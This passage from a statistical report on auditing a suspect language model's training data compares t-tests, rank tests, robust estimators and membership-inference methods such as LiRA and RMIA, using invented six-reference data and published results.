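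where Z is a standard normal variable. With six references the rate is 27%, and with twenty it is 36%. As the number of references grows, it approaches 50%. Estimating τ from the data and using a t-distribution helps only slightly, lowering the rate for six references to 24%.

Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they compare one brain-damaged patient with a few healthy controls. MRC CBU's *Comparing a within subjects group difference to that of a single case*, an advice page for brain researchers, describes two options. One treats the patient's score as a constant and tests whether the controls' average differs from it. The other, by Crawford and Howell (1998), assumes that the patient's score varies as much as a control's. The page describes this second option as more conservative and controversial.

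The false-alarm rate describes how often the procedure would flag clean suspects, and clean suspects differ from one another. Treating the suspect's score as a constant is therefore wrong, even when there is only one suspect. Crawford and Garthwaite (2012), in *Single case research in neuropsychology*, examined five tests for comparing a single patient with controls. Three were equivalent and had grossly inflated false-alarm rates, even higher than the rate from converting the patient's score to a z-score. The Crawford–Howell test kept its false-alarm rate under control.

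### Comparing one suspect with a sample of models

The right comparison divides the mean contrast by the amount that a clean suspect's mean contrast would typically vary:

t = d̄ / (s_d × √(1 + 1/K)), with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, trace this test to a 1981 biology textbook by Sokal and Rohlf. It follows from four steps:

1. If the suspect is clean, its measured score and the K reference scores are independent draws from one normal distribution. Call the variance V. It includes both τ² and the sampling error in one model's score.
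2. The mean contrast is the suspect's score minus the average reference score, so its variance is V + V/K.
3. The suspect's score is the same in every contrast and cannot affect their spread. The variance of the contrasts, s_d², is therefore an estimate of V from K reference scores.
4. Replacing V with s_d² gives a t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

For the invented data, the denominator is 0.0439 × 1.080 = 0.0475. This makes t about 1.34 and the one-sided p-value about 0.12, so the audit does not flag the suspect. The test of the mean gives t = 3.54 and a p-value of 0.008 from the same six numbers. Its t is always √(K + 1) times as large, which is 2.65 times here.

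Rittmo and McIntosh point out that this p-value also estimates the share of the control population that would have a more extreme score than the case. In the audit, an estimated 12% of clean models would score higher than the suspect. This estimate is imprecise because there are only six references, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 40%.

Crawford and Garthwaite also show that the test is equivalent to checking whether the case falls outside a prediction interval. This interval is similar to the meta-analytic one but not identical, because the meta-analytic interval predicts a true contrast and so leaves out sampling error in the new model's score. The t-test has to include the error in the suspect's measured score.

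The next table shows how the number of independent references affects both tests. The middle column assumes that τ is known and sampling error is negligible.

| Independent references | Clean suspects flagged by the test of the mean | Mean contrast needed for a flag in the correct test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 7.7 × s_d |
| 3 | 21% | 3.4 × s_d |
| 6 | 27% | 2.2 × s_d |
| 12 | 32% | 1.9 × s_d |
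| 20 | 36% | 1.8 × s_d |
| Unlimited | 50% | 1.6 × s_d |

The top rows matter when references share a lineage. If six references come from two lineages and the auditor first averages them within each lineage, K is 2, and the mean contrast has to be nearly eight times the standard deviation between the two lineages. Treating the six as separate would lower the threshold but make the test invalid, because closely related models vary less than independent ones.

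The correct test also has limited power. McIntosh notes, in the abstract of a talk on single-case studies, that comparisons of one case with controls have hard upper limits on power. If the property raises the suspect's score by 2τ and sampling error is negligible, six clean references give about 48% power. An unlimited number gives only 64%, because some suspects would have scored well below average without the property. Reaching 80% power takes an effect of about 3.1τ with six references, 2.6τ with twenty and 2.5τ with an unlimited number.

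Beyond about twenty references, then, the best way to gain power is to reduce τ. References that match the suspect more closely will usually differ less from one another. Scores will also usually differ less if they use better-matched comparison texts.

### Why more probes cannot replace more models

For a clean suspect, the variance of the mean contrast is

τ² × (1 + 1/K) + σ_s² + σ_r²/K,

where σ_s and σ_r are the standard errors of the suspect's score and of one reference's score. More probes shrink σ_s and σ_r but leave the first term unchanged. For the invented suspect, removing all the sampling noise from the spread while keeping the mean contrast at 0.0635 would raise t only from 1.34 to 1.36.

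Adding probes raises the false-alarm rate if the auditor treats probes as the unit of analysis. Suppose the auditor averages the six contrasts on each probe, then tests whether the mean of those averages is above zero. If the suspect and references are all clean, τ is 0.020 and the noise is the same as in the invented data, this test flags the suspect 26% of the time with 400 probes, 37% with 1,600 and 44% with 10,000. The same effect probably explains why Nikolić and colleagues saw precision fall with more prompts. The test that treats models as the unit has a false-alarm rate of 5% however many probes the auditor uses.

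Testing across probes supports the narrower claim that the suspect would score higher than the average of these six references on other texts of the same kind, but it can't support claims about clean models the auditor didn't test.

More probes help when sampling error is a large part of the spread. The contrasts for references 1 to 4 have a standard deviation of 0.008, about what sampling error in the reference scores alone would produce. If an audit had only those four references, more probes would lower the threshold for a flag until true differences between the models became the main source of variation.

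### The suspect's noise in every contrast

The usual meta-analysis formulas assume that the errors e_j are independent, but the contrasts in an audit share the suspect's score. If ε_s is the sampling error in the suspect's score and ε_j the error in reference j's score, then e_j = ε_s − ε_j. When the errors of different models are independent,

Var(e_j) = σ_s² + σ_r²

Cov(e_i, e_j) = σ_s² for two different references i and j.

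If all the models are equally noisy, this gives the correlation of 0.5 from the previous section. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial compares several drugs with a single placebo group. If the placebo patients do badly by chance, every drug looks better than it is.

Averaging over references reduces their noise but not the suspect's. For a given suspect, the variance of the mean contrast is

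Var(d̄) = (τ² + σ_r²)/K + σ_s².

The invented contrasts have a sampling variance of 0.000144, half of which (0.000072) comes from the suspect. The usual formula estimates the variance of the mean as s_d²/K = 0.000322. Adding the suspect's share gives 0.000394, which raises the standard error from 0.018 to 0.020 and widens the 95% interval for μ from 0.017–0.110 to about 0.012–0.115.

The shared noise also makes τ̂ slightly too small. The suspect's error shifts all the contrasts equally and so doesn't add to their spread, which means the auditor should subtract only the reference's variance of 0.000072 from s_d². This raises the estimate of τ from 0.042 to 0.043.

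These corrections are small because the six references differ so much, but they matter more when the references are similar. For references 1 to 4, the estimate of τ is zero, and the usual formula gives the mean contrast a standard error of 0.012/√4 = 0.006. Including the shared noise raises the standard error to 0.0095, which is more than 50% larger.

An auditor can estimate the covariances directly instead of assuming a correlation of 0.5. To do so, the auditor resamples the probes many times, using the same resampled probes for every model, and recalculates all the contrasts each time.

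The test of the mean goes wrong for a similar reason. A clean suspect's true score differs from the population average, and this difference also enters every contrast. It adds τ² to each covariance, and averaging over more references cannot remove that term. The t-test with the factor √(1 + 1/K) accounts for both this difference and the suspect's sampling error, so it needs no further correction.

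### How bad references hide the signal

The two bad references keep the t-test from flagging the invented suspect, even though the true property raises the suspect's score well above those of the four good references. A contaminated reference lowers the mean contrast and increases the spread. A mismatched reference with a large positive contrast raises the mean but can increase the spread by even more.

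| References included | Mean contrast | s_d | t | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.064 | 0.044 | 1.34 | 0.12 |
| Without reference 5 (contaminated) | 0.075 | 0.037 | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| Without reference 6 (mismatched) | 0.048 | 0.026 | 1.72 | 0.08 |
| Without either | 0.059 | 0.008 | 6.7 | 0.003 |

Removing either bad reference is not enough for a flag at the 5% level, because the other still inflates the spread. Reference 6 raises the p-value even though its contrast is the largest in the data. If that contrast had been 0.060 instead of 0.140, the p-value with all six references would have been about 0.05. As one contrast grows without limit, t approaches 1/√(K + 1), which is 0.38 for six references, so one extremely mismatched reference is enough to prevent a flag.

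A mismatched reference therefore makes a false accusation less likely here, whereas under the any-reference rule it can cause one by itself. The t-test is still vulnerable to false alarms when all the references are mismatched in the same direction. If the suspect has an innocent advantage of one τ over the population the references represent, the false-alarm rate with six references rises from 5% to about 20%.

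An auditor can't choose the last row of the table after seeing the scores, for the reasons given earlier. Deeks and colleagues give similar advice about medical studies, and recommend reporting the analysis with and without the outlying studies. Medians and trimmed means also limit the influence of outlying references, without requiring the auditor to choose which ones to remove.

### What a few chosen models can support

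Six references give a poor estimate of the between-model spread even if none of them is bad. For the invented data, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 0.026 to 0.107, a fourfold range. With twenty references, the upper limit would be about twice the lower one.

This uncertainty makes many prediction intervals too narrow. The formula of Higgins and colleagues uses a single estimate of τ². It also relies on a large-sample approximation, as Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018) point out in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*. Noma and Schwarzer simulated analyses with 4 to 20 studies and found that intervals of this type contained the new true effect substantially less often than the intended 95%, especially with few studies. Their own method draws many plausible values of τ² and combines the predictions, which gave better coverage and wider intervals. In *Prediction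 intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, Kronthaler and Held (2025) also allow for uncertainty in τ² and report that their intervals typically reach 95% coverage with more than three studies.

The t-test avoids this problem when the references are equally noisy, because the t-distribution already allows for the uncertainty in s_d. However, its threshold is high when there are few references. An auditor can lower the threshold by measuring the spread elsewhere, for example by scoring many clean models on neutral collections of text of the same kind. If τ measured this way were 0.020, the invented mean contrast of 0.0635 would have a z-value of 2.7 and a p-value of about 0.003. A Bayesian analysis can include this information as a prior distribution. Higgins and colleagues favour Bayesian methods for prediction because they allow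 for uncertainty in both μ and τ, but warn that the results can be sensitive to the prior.

The test also assumes that clean models' scores are normally distributed, and six references are too few to check this. Four of the invented contrasts lie within 0.018 of one another and the other two are far from them, which looks more like a mixture of good and bad references than a single normal population.

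Auditors don't choose references at random, but Higgins and colleagues argue that a random-effects analysis doesn't require random sampling of studies. In the Bayesian version, it is enough that the effects are exchangeable, meaning that nobody has a reason in advance to expect one to be larger than another. In an audit, a clean suspect has to be exchangeable with the references. A suspect a year newer than every reference fails this condition because of ordinary progress.

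With enough references, the auditor could adjust for release date by regression, but Deeks and colleagues advise against such regressions with fewer than ten studies. The choice of references also determines τ. Six siblings from one developer may differ so little that any outside model looks suspicious, while medical, coding and general models may differ so much from each other that almost no model looks suspicious.

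Even with a well-chosen set of references, τ̂ is hard to interpret. Higgins and colleagues distinguish real diversity between studies from bias in how researchers ran them, and note that the two can be hard to separate in practice. In an audit, τ should reflect only the ordinary differences among clean models that resemble the suspect. The estimate of 0.042 also reflects the contamination of reference 5 and the mismatch of reference 6, and we cannot tell from the six contrasts how much each source contributes.

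## Ranking the suspect among the references

A rank test uses only the order of the scores, so unlike the t-test, it doesn't assume a normal distribution. It also shows that six references alone can establish little.

### How often a clean suspect comes first

A clean suspect that is exchangeable with K clean references has the same chance of finishing in each of the K + 1 places. To score higher than at least u references, it must finish in one of the top K − u + 1 places, which has probability

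(K − u + 1) / (K + 1).

| A clean suspect scores higher than | With 6 references | With 19 references |
|---|---|---|
| all of them | 14% | 5% |
| all, or all but one | 29% | 10% |
| at least four | 43% | 80% |
| at least one | 86% | 95% |

The matching p-value is

p = (1 + C) / (K + 1),

where C is the number of references that score at least as high as the suspect. This p-value has a floor of 1/(K + 1), which the suspect reaches by coming first. A claim at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 references, and a claim at the 1% level needs 99.

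The invented suspect has a positive contrast with all six references, so C is zero and p is 1/7, or 0.14. With six references, p can't be lower than this, even if the suspect were ten times as far ahead. The suspect leads reference 5 by only a third of a standard error, so reference 5 might come first with a fresh set of probes. That would raise p to 2/7, or 0.29.

More probes would settle the order of the seven true scores, but the suspect could still take only one of seven places. With six references, an auditor therefore cannot claim a 5% false-alarm rate for clean models in general without further assumptions. The auditor could lower the rate to 5% by randomly flagging only 35% of the suspects that come first, but the audit's power could then never exceed 35%.

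A normal distribution is one such assumption, and it can greatly change the p-value. With all six references, the t-test gave a p-value of 0.12, close to the rank test's 0.14. Without the two bad references, the t-test's p-value fell to 0.003, while the rank test's rose to 0.20. Four references provide almost no direct evidence of how often a clean model would score as high as the suspect, so the 0.003 comes from extending a normal curve far beyond their scores.

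The assumption matters less when there are more references. If the property raises the suspect's score by 2τ and sampling error is negligible, then with 19 references the rank test has about 56% power at the 5% level, and the t-test has about 59%.

### Why the all-references rule can still promise 5%

The all-references rule has a 5% level with any number of references, but this limit applies only when the suspect does not truly score higher than every reference in the audit, which is the rule's null hypothesis. One clean suspect in seven does truly score higher than all six references, so the limit does not cover it. The 14% in the table is therefore consistent with the 5% level.

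With unlimited probes, the rule would therefore flag 14% of clean suspects. With fewer probes the rate is lower, and it can't exceed 14% if the models' scores are equally noisy, because a suspect significantly above every reference also ranks first on measured scores. The all-references rule is in effect a rank test that also requires the suspect's lead to be significant. This requirement guards against noise but not against ordinary differences between models.

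The rank test's 14% false-positive rate holds only if all six references are exchangeable with the suspect. The all-references rule keeps its false-positive rate within 5% as long as one reference has a true score at least as high as the suspect's would be if it were clean.

### What bad references do to the rank

A contaminated reference tends to score high. It adds to C and makes the test too strict. A reference with a positive mismatch scores low, so it enlarges the denominator without adding to C, and the test becomes too lenient. (A reference that scores high for innocent reasons has the same effect as a contaminated one.)

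Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out the size of both effects. They studied the same p-value in outlier detection, where a list of supposedly legitimate transactions might include a few unnoticed frauds. With K₀ good references and K₁ bad ones, the false-alarm rate at level α is at most

α − [K₁ / (K₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − q),

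where q is the expected share of bad references that score no higher than the cutoff for a flag. The test is too strict if q is below 1 − α, and may be too lenient if q is above it.

Suppose 5 of 19 references are so badly mismatched that they always score lowest. Then q is 1, and the limit rises from 5% to 6.7%, or 1/15, because the suspect is effectively ranked against only the other 14. This increase is small compared with the effect under the any-reference rule, where one such reference can cause a false alarm.

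A fully contaminated reference can sharply reduce the test's power, because it is as likely to outscore a guilty suspect as to score below it. With 19 references, the suspect must rank first to be flagged at the 5% level, so one such reference limits the power to 50% and three limit it to 25%. With 39 references, the suspect can rank second and still be flagged at that level, so one contaminated reference can outscore it without preventing a flag.

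In experiments on six sets of images, Bashari and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The actual rate was 0.8% when 1% of the reference images were outliers and 0.4% when 5% were. With 5% outliers, removing all of them would have nearly doubled the power.

Removing the highest-scoring references can remove good references along with the outliers. When Bashari and colleagues removed as many top-scoring images as there were outliers, the false-alarm rate rose to between 1.7% and 3.6%. When they instead inspected the 50 highest-scoring images and removed only confirmed outliers, the rate stayed at about 1% and they recovered most of the lost power.

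Before scoring the suspect, an auditor could similarly inspect the training histories of the highest-scoring references and remove only those with proven exposure. But the theorem behind this method holds only if the auditor inspects at most α(K + 1) references, which at the 5% level means one out of 19 and none out of six. Training records are also much harder to judge than images, and inspecting only the high-scoring references leaves every low-scoring mismatched reference in place.

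A small, fully checked list could not replace a large one. When Bashari and colleagues checked 50 random images and kept only the good ones, the test had no power at the 1% level, because 50 references cannot give a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%.

### Correcting for a limited number of bad references

If the auditor can justify a limit b on the number of bad references, two corrections keep the false-alarm rate within the chosen level. Dubey, Guha and colleagues (2025) proved this in *LLmFPCA-detect* for a method for detecting people whose dated texts, such as customer reviews, are unusual. Which correction to use depends on how the bad references got onto the list.

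In the milder case, the bad entries arose regardless of the scores. For example, several developers may have used the same web crawl long before anyone planned an audit. The corrected p-value is

p = (1 + C) / (K − b + 1).

At least K − b references are good and exchangeable with a clean suspect. If the auditor knew which ones they were, an ordinary rank among them would give a valid p-value. The corrected p-value is never smaller than that one, because C also counts any bad references that score high and the denominator uses the smallest possible number of good ones.

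In the worse case, the bad entries may depend on the scores. An accuser who supplies the reference list might replace the highest-scoring clean models with weaker ones. The good references that remain are then no longer a fair sample, and the p-value becomes

p = (1 + b + C) / (K + 1).

This formula counts every replaced reference as having outscored the suspect. The count for the original list can't exceed C + b, so the corrected p-value is at least as large as the original.

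The table shows the smallest p-value that each formula can give, and the number of references needed to reach 5%.

| | No correction | Bad entries arose regardless of scores | Bad entries may depend on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 references, up to 2 bad | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 40 references, up to 4 bad | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.12 |
| References needed for 5%, up to 4 bad | 19 | 23 | 99 |

With 40 references and b = 4, the stronger correction gives a p-value of at least 5/41, or about 0.12, so the audit can't reach the 5% level however high the suspect scores. Dubey and colleagues found the same limitation in simulations. When they replaced the highest-scoring references, both the uncorrected test and the milder correction raised too many false alarms. The stronger correction kept the false alarm rate within 5%, but once they replaced 10% of the references, none of their 900 reference groups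 was large enough to allow a rejection.

Both corrections protect an innocent suspect from low-scoring bad references, but they can only raise the p-value, so they cannot recover the power lost to contaminated references.

The limit b has to come from outside the scores. Dubey and colleagues warn that an estimate of the bad share in a whole population doesn't limit the number in a particular list. In a model audit, the limit would come from training histories, and it should allow for a whole lineage being bad at once.

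The proofs use only the order of the scores, so they apply to language models as well as to reviewers. But they require a clean suspect to be exchangeable with the good references. Dubey and colleagues broke this condition in one simulation by giving only the test subjects a different pattern of observation times, and the false-alarm rate at the 5% level rose to 12.7%. Shared lineage also breaks the condition. If six references come from two lineages of near-identical siblings and a clean suspect comes from a third, the suspect will rank first nearly a third of the time.

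### Getting below the floor with a fitted curve

Researchers who test whether a model was trained on a particular example often need false-alarm rates of 0.1% or less. A pure rank test would require at least 999 references to reach such a rate. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) avoided needing that many by fitting a normal curve to the reference scores. They called their method the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), and it has two versions.

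The "online" version uses references trained with the example and references trained without it. It fits one normal curve to each group, then divides the height of the first curve at the suspect's score by the height of the second. A high ratio suggests that the suspect trained on the example. The "offline" version uses only references trained without the example, which is the usual situation in an audit. It calculates

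p = P(Z ≥ suspect's score), where Z is normal with the references' mean and standard deviation.

For image classifiers, the score is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Carlini and colleagues chose this transformation because its values are approximately normally distributed, unlike those of p or log(p).

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" reports that LiRA matched the results of a pure rank test by Ye and colleagues with 400 times fewer models. With 256 references and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, LiRA's online version found 8.4% of the training examples in one set of small photographs, and its offline version found 7.1%. Watson and colleagues' method, which subtracts the average reference score, found 1.3%.

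The offline formula treats the estimated mean and standard deviation as exact, which is risky with few references. For the invented suspect, the mean contrast is 1.45 standard deviations, and the formula gives a p-value of 0.07, while the t-test gives 0.12. Even if clean scores were normally distributed, with six references a 5% threshold would flag about 9% of clean suspects, and a 0.1% threshold would flag about 1.8%.

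Researchers can correct for this because they test thousands of examples of known status and can set the threshold from the results. An auditor with one suspect and one collection of texts usually can't. LiRA's success also varies between models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that it is strongly related to the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss, so good results on overfitted models may not carry over to others.

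### Ranking texts instead of models

The floor depends on how many things the auditor ranks, and texts are much easier to collect than models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, used this in their Robust Membership Inference Attack, or RMIA, which can work with a single reference. It has three steps:

1. For the candidate text x, divide its probability under the suspect by its average probability under the references. Call the ratio a(x).
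2. Calculate the same ratio, a(z), for each of many other texts z that the suspect did not train on.
3. Find the share of those texts for which a(x)/a(z) is at least γ, a threshold of 1 or slightly more. A high share suggests that the suspect trained on x.

With γ = 1, the result is the candidate's rank among the other texts. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used small photographs to compare RMIA with offline LiRA and the rank test by Ye and colleagues. The table gives the AUC for each method.

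| Method | 1 reference | 4 references | 127 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among reference models | 0.637 | 0.635 | 0.644 |
| LiRA, offline | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.552 |
| RMIA | 0.686 | 0.710 | 0.717 |

Offline LiRA performed much worse in these experiments than in the results Carlini and colleagues had published, although the experiments used the original code. Adding references hardly changed RMIA's AUC but helped at very low false-alarm rates. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, RMIA found 2.9% of the training examples with 4 references and 4.2% with 127.

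An auditor with only six reference models could apply the same idea to whole collections. If the candidate collection has a larger average contrast than each of 99 neutral collections of the same kind, its rank p-value is 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the candidate collection is exchangeable with the neutral ones, so a small p-value shows that the suspect is unusually good at these texts. But a clean suspect might also get this result if it had trained on a lot of discussion of the same subjects. A contaminated reference would still hide the signal.

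### How much additional references help

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of these methods on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters. To study the effect of the number of references, they used a 140-million-parameter model trained once on 7 million web texts. Each text was in the training data of about half the references, as in the online version of LiRA.

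LiRA's AUC rose by 13.3% between 1 and 8 references and by a further 7.6% between 8 and 64. Going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, and the AUC never reached 0.7. RMIA did better with few references and LiRA with many. With 4 references, the AUC was 0.643 for RMIA and 0.594 for LiRA, while with 64 it was 0.658 and 0.678. The two were about equal at 16. (LiRA was also ahead with only 1 or 2 references, which Hayes and colleagues do not explain.)

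In most audits, none of the reference models trained on the candidate texts. Hayes and colleagues also tested this offline setting on a smaller model, with about 64 references per text, and RMIA did better than LiRA.

RMIA has its own lower limit, because a rank among 10,000 texts can't support a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000. The choice of score also affected LiRA, whose AUC was 0.678 with the model's loss but only 0.576 with its average logit, the raw output before conversion to a probability.

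Even a very high rank was weak evidence about a single text. Hayes and colleagues tested LiRA on a pool of texts, half of which were in the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, 287 were not. Repeated training made detection easier, raising the AUC for another model of the same size from 0.573 after the first pass through its data to 0.797 after the tenth. So if a model trained on each text only once, a verdict on a single text is doubtful even with hundreds of references. An auditor would gain more by pooling many texts, as in the OLMo 2 experiment.

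### References that are exchangeable by design

An auditor can sometimes generate references that are exchangeable with the suspect, instead of hoping that existing models are. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) does this for API relays, which are companies that resell access to other developers' models. A dishonest relay can use the model the customer paid for in the first few turns of a conversation, then switch to a cheaper one.

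Tian's test, LINEUP, sends the same conversation history to the official model several times and ranks the relay's reply among the official replies. If the relay is honest, all the replies are random draws from the same model given the same history, so they are exchangeable whatever score the auditor uses to rank them. The auditor doesn't have to allow for variation between models.

The floor still applies to each turn. Tian proves that with m references, a test of one turn at level α has power of at most (m + 1)α, which at the 5% level is 25% for four references and 35% for six. LINEUP therefore combines the p-values from several turns with Fisher's method. This is valid because the auditor draws new references at each turn, so an honest relay's p-values are independent.

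With four references per turn and four turns, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions and flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. The tests covered two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the 16 reference calls cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. An auditor of a single suspect can't gain power in the same way by repeating the ranking with new probes, because each ranking would compare the same seven models and a clean suspect that truly scores highest would keep coming first.

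Small departures from the design can break the exchangeability. When Tian collected the official replies two to four days after the relay's, the test rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions. References from fresh conversations produced more false alarms. With them, a test that asked models for random numbers flagged an honest Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and an honest Gemma, an open model from Google, in all of them. The choice of score also determines which differences the test detects. In tests on open models, a likelihood score rejected every honest session in which only the sampling temperature, which sets how random the replies are, had changed. A classifier trained to recognise models was mostly unaffected by such changes.

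In training-data audits, the 50 clean copies that Chen and Du trained come closest to this design, but they are exchangeable with a clean suspect only if the auditor has accurately imitated the suspect's training. Making the texts exchangeable can be easier. A publisher could write documents in matched pairs and flip a coin to decide which one of each pair to release, much as Banaei and colleagues chose which documents to insert. A suspect that had not trained on the released documents would be equally likely to favour either member of each pair, so the test would remain valid even with poor reference models.

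## Using medians and trimmed means when some references are bad

In the invented data, the t-test did not flag the suspect because two bad references made the six contrasts far more spread out than the four from good references. Robust statistics offers averages and measures of spread that a few extreme values cannot change much. They work only if most of the references are good, and even then some bias remains.

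### Contamination and breakdown

The standard model of bad data comes from the statistician Peter Huber. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, looks for estimators that hold up when most values come from a normal distribution and a minority come from somewhere else:

F = (1 − ε)G + εH.

Here G is the distribution of the good values, H that of the bad ones, and ε the share of values that are bad. In an audit, G describes the contrasts with well-matched, clean references. H could be almost anything, because contaminated and mismatched references usually produce errors in opposite directions.

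An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad values that can move its estimate arbitrarily far. With six references, the common estimators compare as follows.

| Estimator | Treatment of extreme contrasts | Bad references needed to push it arbitrarily far |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Counts them in full | 1 of 6 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and the lowest | 2 of 6 |
| Huber estimator | Limits their pull | 3 of 6 |
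| Median | Averages the middle two contrasts | 3 of 6 |

The Huber estimator is the value m that solves

Σ ψ((d_j − m)/S) = 0,

where S is a robust measure of spread. The function ψ(x) equals x between −k and k, and stays at −k or k beyond that. A contrast close to the centre therefore counts as it would in a mean, while a distant one pulls no harder than a contrast k spreads away. A common choice is k = 1.345. A very small k gives the median and a very large one gives the mean.

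A practical drawback of the trimmed mean is that the auditor has to decide in advance how many values to drop. Dropping too few leaves a bad reference in the average, and dropping too many discards good ones.

### Robust estimates are still biased

When the fraction of bad references is below an estimator's breakdown point, they can still bias the estimate, but only by a limited amount. Suppose the good contrasts are normal with standard deviation τ, and all the bad ones lie far above them. If one reference in six is bad, the half of the values below the median are all good, and they make up 0.5/(5/6), or 60%, of the good values. The median is therefore at the 60th percentile of the good distribution, which is 0.25τ too high. With two bad references in six, it is at the 75th percentile, which is 0.67τ too high. In general, if a fraction ε of the references is bad, the median is at the 1/(2(1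 − ε)) quantile of the good distribution, and its error grows without bound as ε approaches one half.

If τ is 0.020, two badly mismatched references make a clean suspect look about 0.013 nats more suspicious than it is, and two contaminated references reduce a real signal by the same amount.

*Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) credits Huber with showing that the median has the smallest maximum bias of any estimator that shifts along with the data. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) explains why some bias is unavoidable. If one score in six is bad, two good distributions whose centres are 0.51τ apart can produce the same mixture of good and bad scores. Even with more references drawn from that mixture, we cannot tell which centre is the true one, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.25τ in one of the two cases.

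Huber's best-known result, on the estimator named after him, doesn't settle which estimator to use in an audit. The result assumes that the bad values lie symmetrically around the centre, as *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) points out, but contaminated references all err in the same direction.

### The six references again

The six contrasts, in order, are 0.004, 0.052, 0.055, 0.060, 0.070 and 0.140. The median is halfway between 0.055 and 0.060, or 0.0575. The trimmed mean drops 0.004 and 0.140 and averages the other four, which gives 0.059. The Huber estimator also gives 0.059, because the two extreme contrasts have equal and opposite effects on it. All three are close to the ordinary mean of 0.0635.

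The measures of spread disagree much more. The usual robust choice is the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

1. Take the distance of each contrast from the median. In order, the distances are 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.0055, 0.0125, 0.0535 and 0.0825.
2. Take the median of these distances, which is 0.009.
3. Multiply by 1.4826, so that the result estimates the standard deviation when the data are normal. This gives 0.013.

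Dividing the median contrast by the scaled MAD gives a robust z-value of 0.0575/0.0133, or about 4.3, whereas the t-test gave only 1.34. The two bad references barely affect the MAD, so the robust method flags the suspect while the random-effects prediction interval includes zero.

The example favors robust methods because the two bad references err in opposite directions. If reference 6 were also contaminated and had a contrast of 0.004, the median would be 0.0535, but the trimmed mean would fall to 0.043 because trimming would remove only one of the two low values. The robust z-value would fall to 3.1.

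### Finding the right cutoff for a robust z-value

Under a normal distribution, a z-value of 4.3 has a one-sided p-value of about 8 in a million. This assumes the spread is known, but the MAD of six values is a very rough estimate and tends to be too small. If clean models' scores are normal and all six references are clean, the scaled MAD averages about 0.84 of the true standard deviation, and it is sometimes nearly zero because four scores happen to be close together.

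Under those assumptions, the usual cutoff of 1.64 would flag about 14% of clean suspects. A 5% false-alarm rate requires a cutoff of about 3.1. The invented suspect's score of 4.3 still exceeds that, but a clean suspect would score that high in about 2.4% of audits, so the p-value is 0.024 instead of 0.000008. Even this p-value depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, since a rank test with six references can't give a p-value below 0.14.

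When every reference is clean, the robust test has less power than the t-test. If the property raises the suspect's score by 2τ and sampling error is negligible, the robust test has about 38% power with six references, compared with 48% for the t-test. Most of the loss comes from the imprecise MAD, because the median locates the centre nearly as well as the mean.

A more serious objection is that a clean suspect could also be an outlier. Reference 6 is mismatched but clean, and it scores about 0.08 below a typical reference. If one clean model can score that far below the others, another might score 0.06 above them. The robust z-value shows that the suspect differs from the well-behaved majority, but a clean outlier would too. Suppose one clean model in six is such an outlier, equally often high or low. A clean suspect then has about an 8% chance of being a high outlier, which the test would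 nearly always flag, and the total false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 12%.

A contaminated reference carries no information about how clean models vary, so the auditor loses nothing by limiting its influence. A mismatched reference, however, shows how much a clean model can differ from the others, so the auditor can safely discount it only if its training history gives a reason for the mismatch that doesn't apply to the suspect, such as a much earlier release date.

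### Removing the outliers and testing again

A t-test on the four contrasts left after deleting references 5 and 6 gives a t of 6.7 on 3 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.003, but this p-value is not valid if the auditor deleted those references because of their scores.

The t-test assumes that the four references are an ordinary sample of clean models, but the middle four of six values lie closer together than four random values would, so their standard deviation is too small and t is too large. Even if all six references are clean and the auditor always drops the highest and lowest, the remaining four have a standard deviation only about 64% of the true one on average. A nominal 5% test would then flag roughly 10% of clean suspects. The false positive rate could be higher still if the auditor decides how many to drop after looking at the scores, and nobody can calculate that rate without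 knowing what the auditor would have done with other scores.

The median and trimmed mean also discount extreme values, but they do so by a fixed rule whose cutoff the auditor can calibrate. For the invented data, the calibrated robust test gives a p-value eight times as large as the one from deleting two references and testing as if they had never been included.

### Heavy tails and outlier components

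Instead of replacing the mean, the auditor can keep the random-effects model and drop its assumption that true contrasts are normal. One option is a t-distribution, whose heavier tails make extreme values less surprising. Fitting it gives each contrast a weight proportional to

(ν + 1)/(ν + z_j²),

where ν is the degrees of freedom and z_j is the number of spreads between the contrast and the centre. With ν = 4 and the robust estimates as the centre and spread, references 1 to 4 get weights between 1.0 and 1.2. Reference 5 gets 0.25 and reference 6 gets 0.12.

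The heavy tails also apply to the suspect, which partly answers the objection about innocent outliers. If the spread were known to be 0.013, a z-value of 4.3 would have a p-value of about 0.006 under this t-distribution, hundreds of times larger than under a normal distribution. Six references are too few to determine whether ν should be 4 or 40, so the auditor has to choose it on other grounds.

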